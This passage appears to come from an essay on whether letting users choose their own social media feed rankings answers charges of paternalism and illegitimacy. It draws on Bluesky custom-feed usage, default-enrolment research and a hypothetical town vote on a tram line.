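Critics also fear that people would choose to hear only from those who agree with them. Fukuyama and his co-authors conceded that conspiracy-minded groups might choose services that reinforce their beliefs, but thought breaking up the platforms' power mattered more. That is reasonable if the platforms' power is the greater danger, though it doesn't help the people harmed by those beliefs.

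### How many people would choose?

No large platform appears to publish the share of its users who change how their feed is ranked, so the available evidence is indirect. Paper Skygest, one specialised feed among thousands on Bluesky, averaged 1,029 users a day between March and September 2025. Bluesky had over a million daily users, so the feed reached at most about one in a thousand of them. The total for all custom feeds must be higher. Five of the 15 people in the Bonsai study already used other custom feeds, but the researchers had set out to recruit people with varied experience of them.

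Some people who find a feed they like keep using it. About half of the Paper Skygest feed's users mostly stopped using it after the first week, while the rest opened it almost as often after 16 weeks as in the second week. About 810 people used it on at least five days a week. People may keep using a ready-made feed because choosing it takes only one decision, far fewer than designing their own.

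Controls on individual posts produce little information compared with ordinary behaviour. Meta (2022) noted that its "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons gave its models fewer examples to learn from than likes and other interactions, which supplied billions. Users may also have learned that such buttons do little. The Mozilla Foundation found in 2022 that YouTube's "not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube may have improved these controls since.

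Most people will probably stay with the default they are given. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Retirement savings matter much more than the order of a feed, so there is little reason to think that viewers would take more trouble over the feed.

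Offering viewers an easy switch can answer the charge of paternalism even if few of them use it, because someone who knows about the switch and doesn't use it has little ground for calling the ranking paternalistic. But viewers have to know that the switch exists, it has to work, and their choice has to last until they change it. A setting buried in a menu doesn't meet these conditions, and neither does a request that lapses after three days.

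The option to switch feeds does little for the tram opponents, however, if few viewers use it. The crowd ranking cut their audience among 50,000 viewers from 10,000 to about 6,500. Suppose one viewer in ten changes to a feed that puts the opponents' video first. These 5,000 viewers add 1,000 to the audience, and the 45,000 who stay add about 5,850. The total is about 6,850, so the opponents recover only a tenth of their loss, and whoever sets the default still decides most of what the town sees.

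### The neighbours

If all users chose their own feeds, the objection about legitimacy would be weaker but would not disappear. The opponents would lose their audience through thousands of separate decisions by their neighbours instead of one decision by a company, and speakers have no right to make people listen. But the neighbours would have chosen feeds without deciding to reject the video, and most would never learn what their feed had left out.

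Letting users choose works least well when content harms other people. A man who picks a feed full of false claims about vaccines has consented to it, but the baby he lives with has not. Choice may even do more harm than a shared ranking, because the people most inclined to believe and repeat such claims are also the most likely to turn off any ranking that demotes them. A platform could apply a few limits to every feed and leave the rest to its users. On Bluesky, for example, users could then pick any of 40,000 feeds, but none could promote a fake cure for cancer. Someone would still need the authority to set those limits for people who had not chosen them.

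Individual choice can also weaken shared experience, a loss that no single user would notice. The statement in the Civic Tech Field Guide warns of this risk from extreme personalisation, though it predicts that people's wish for connection will hold them together. A town about to vote on a tram line benefits if both sides have seen some of the same arguments. But each voter may reasonably prefer a feed about something else, and she cannot use her own settings to make her neighbours watch the debate.
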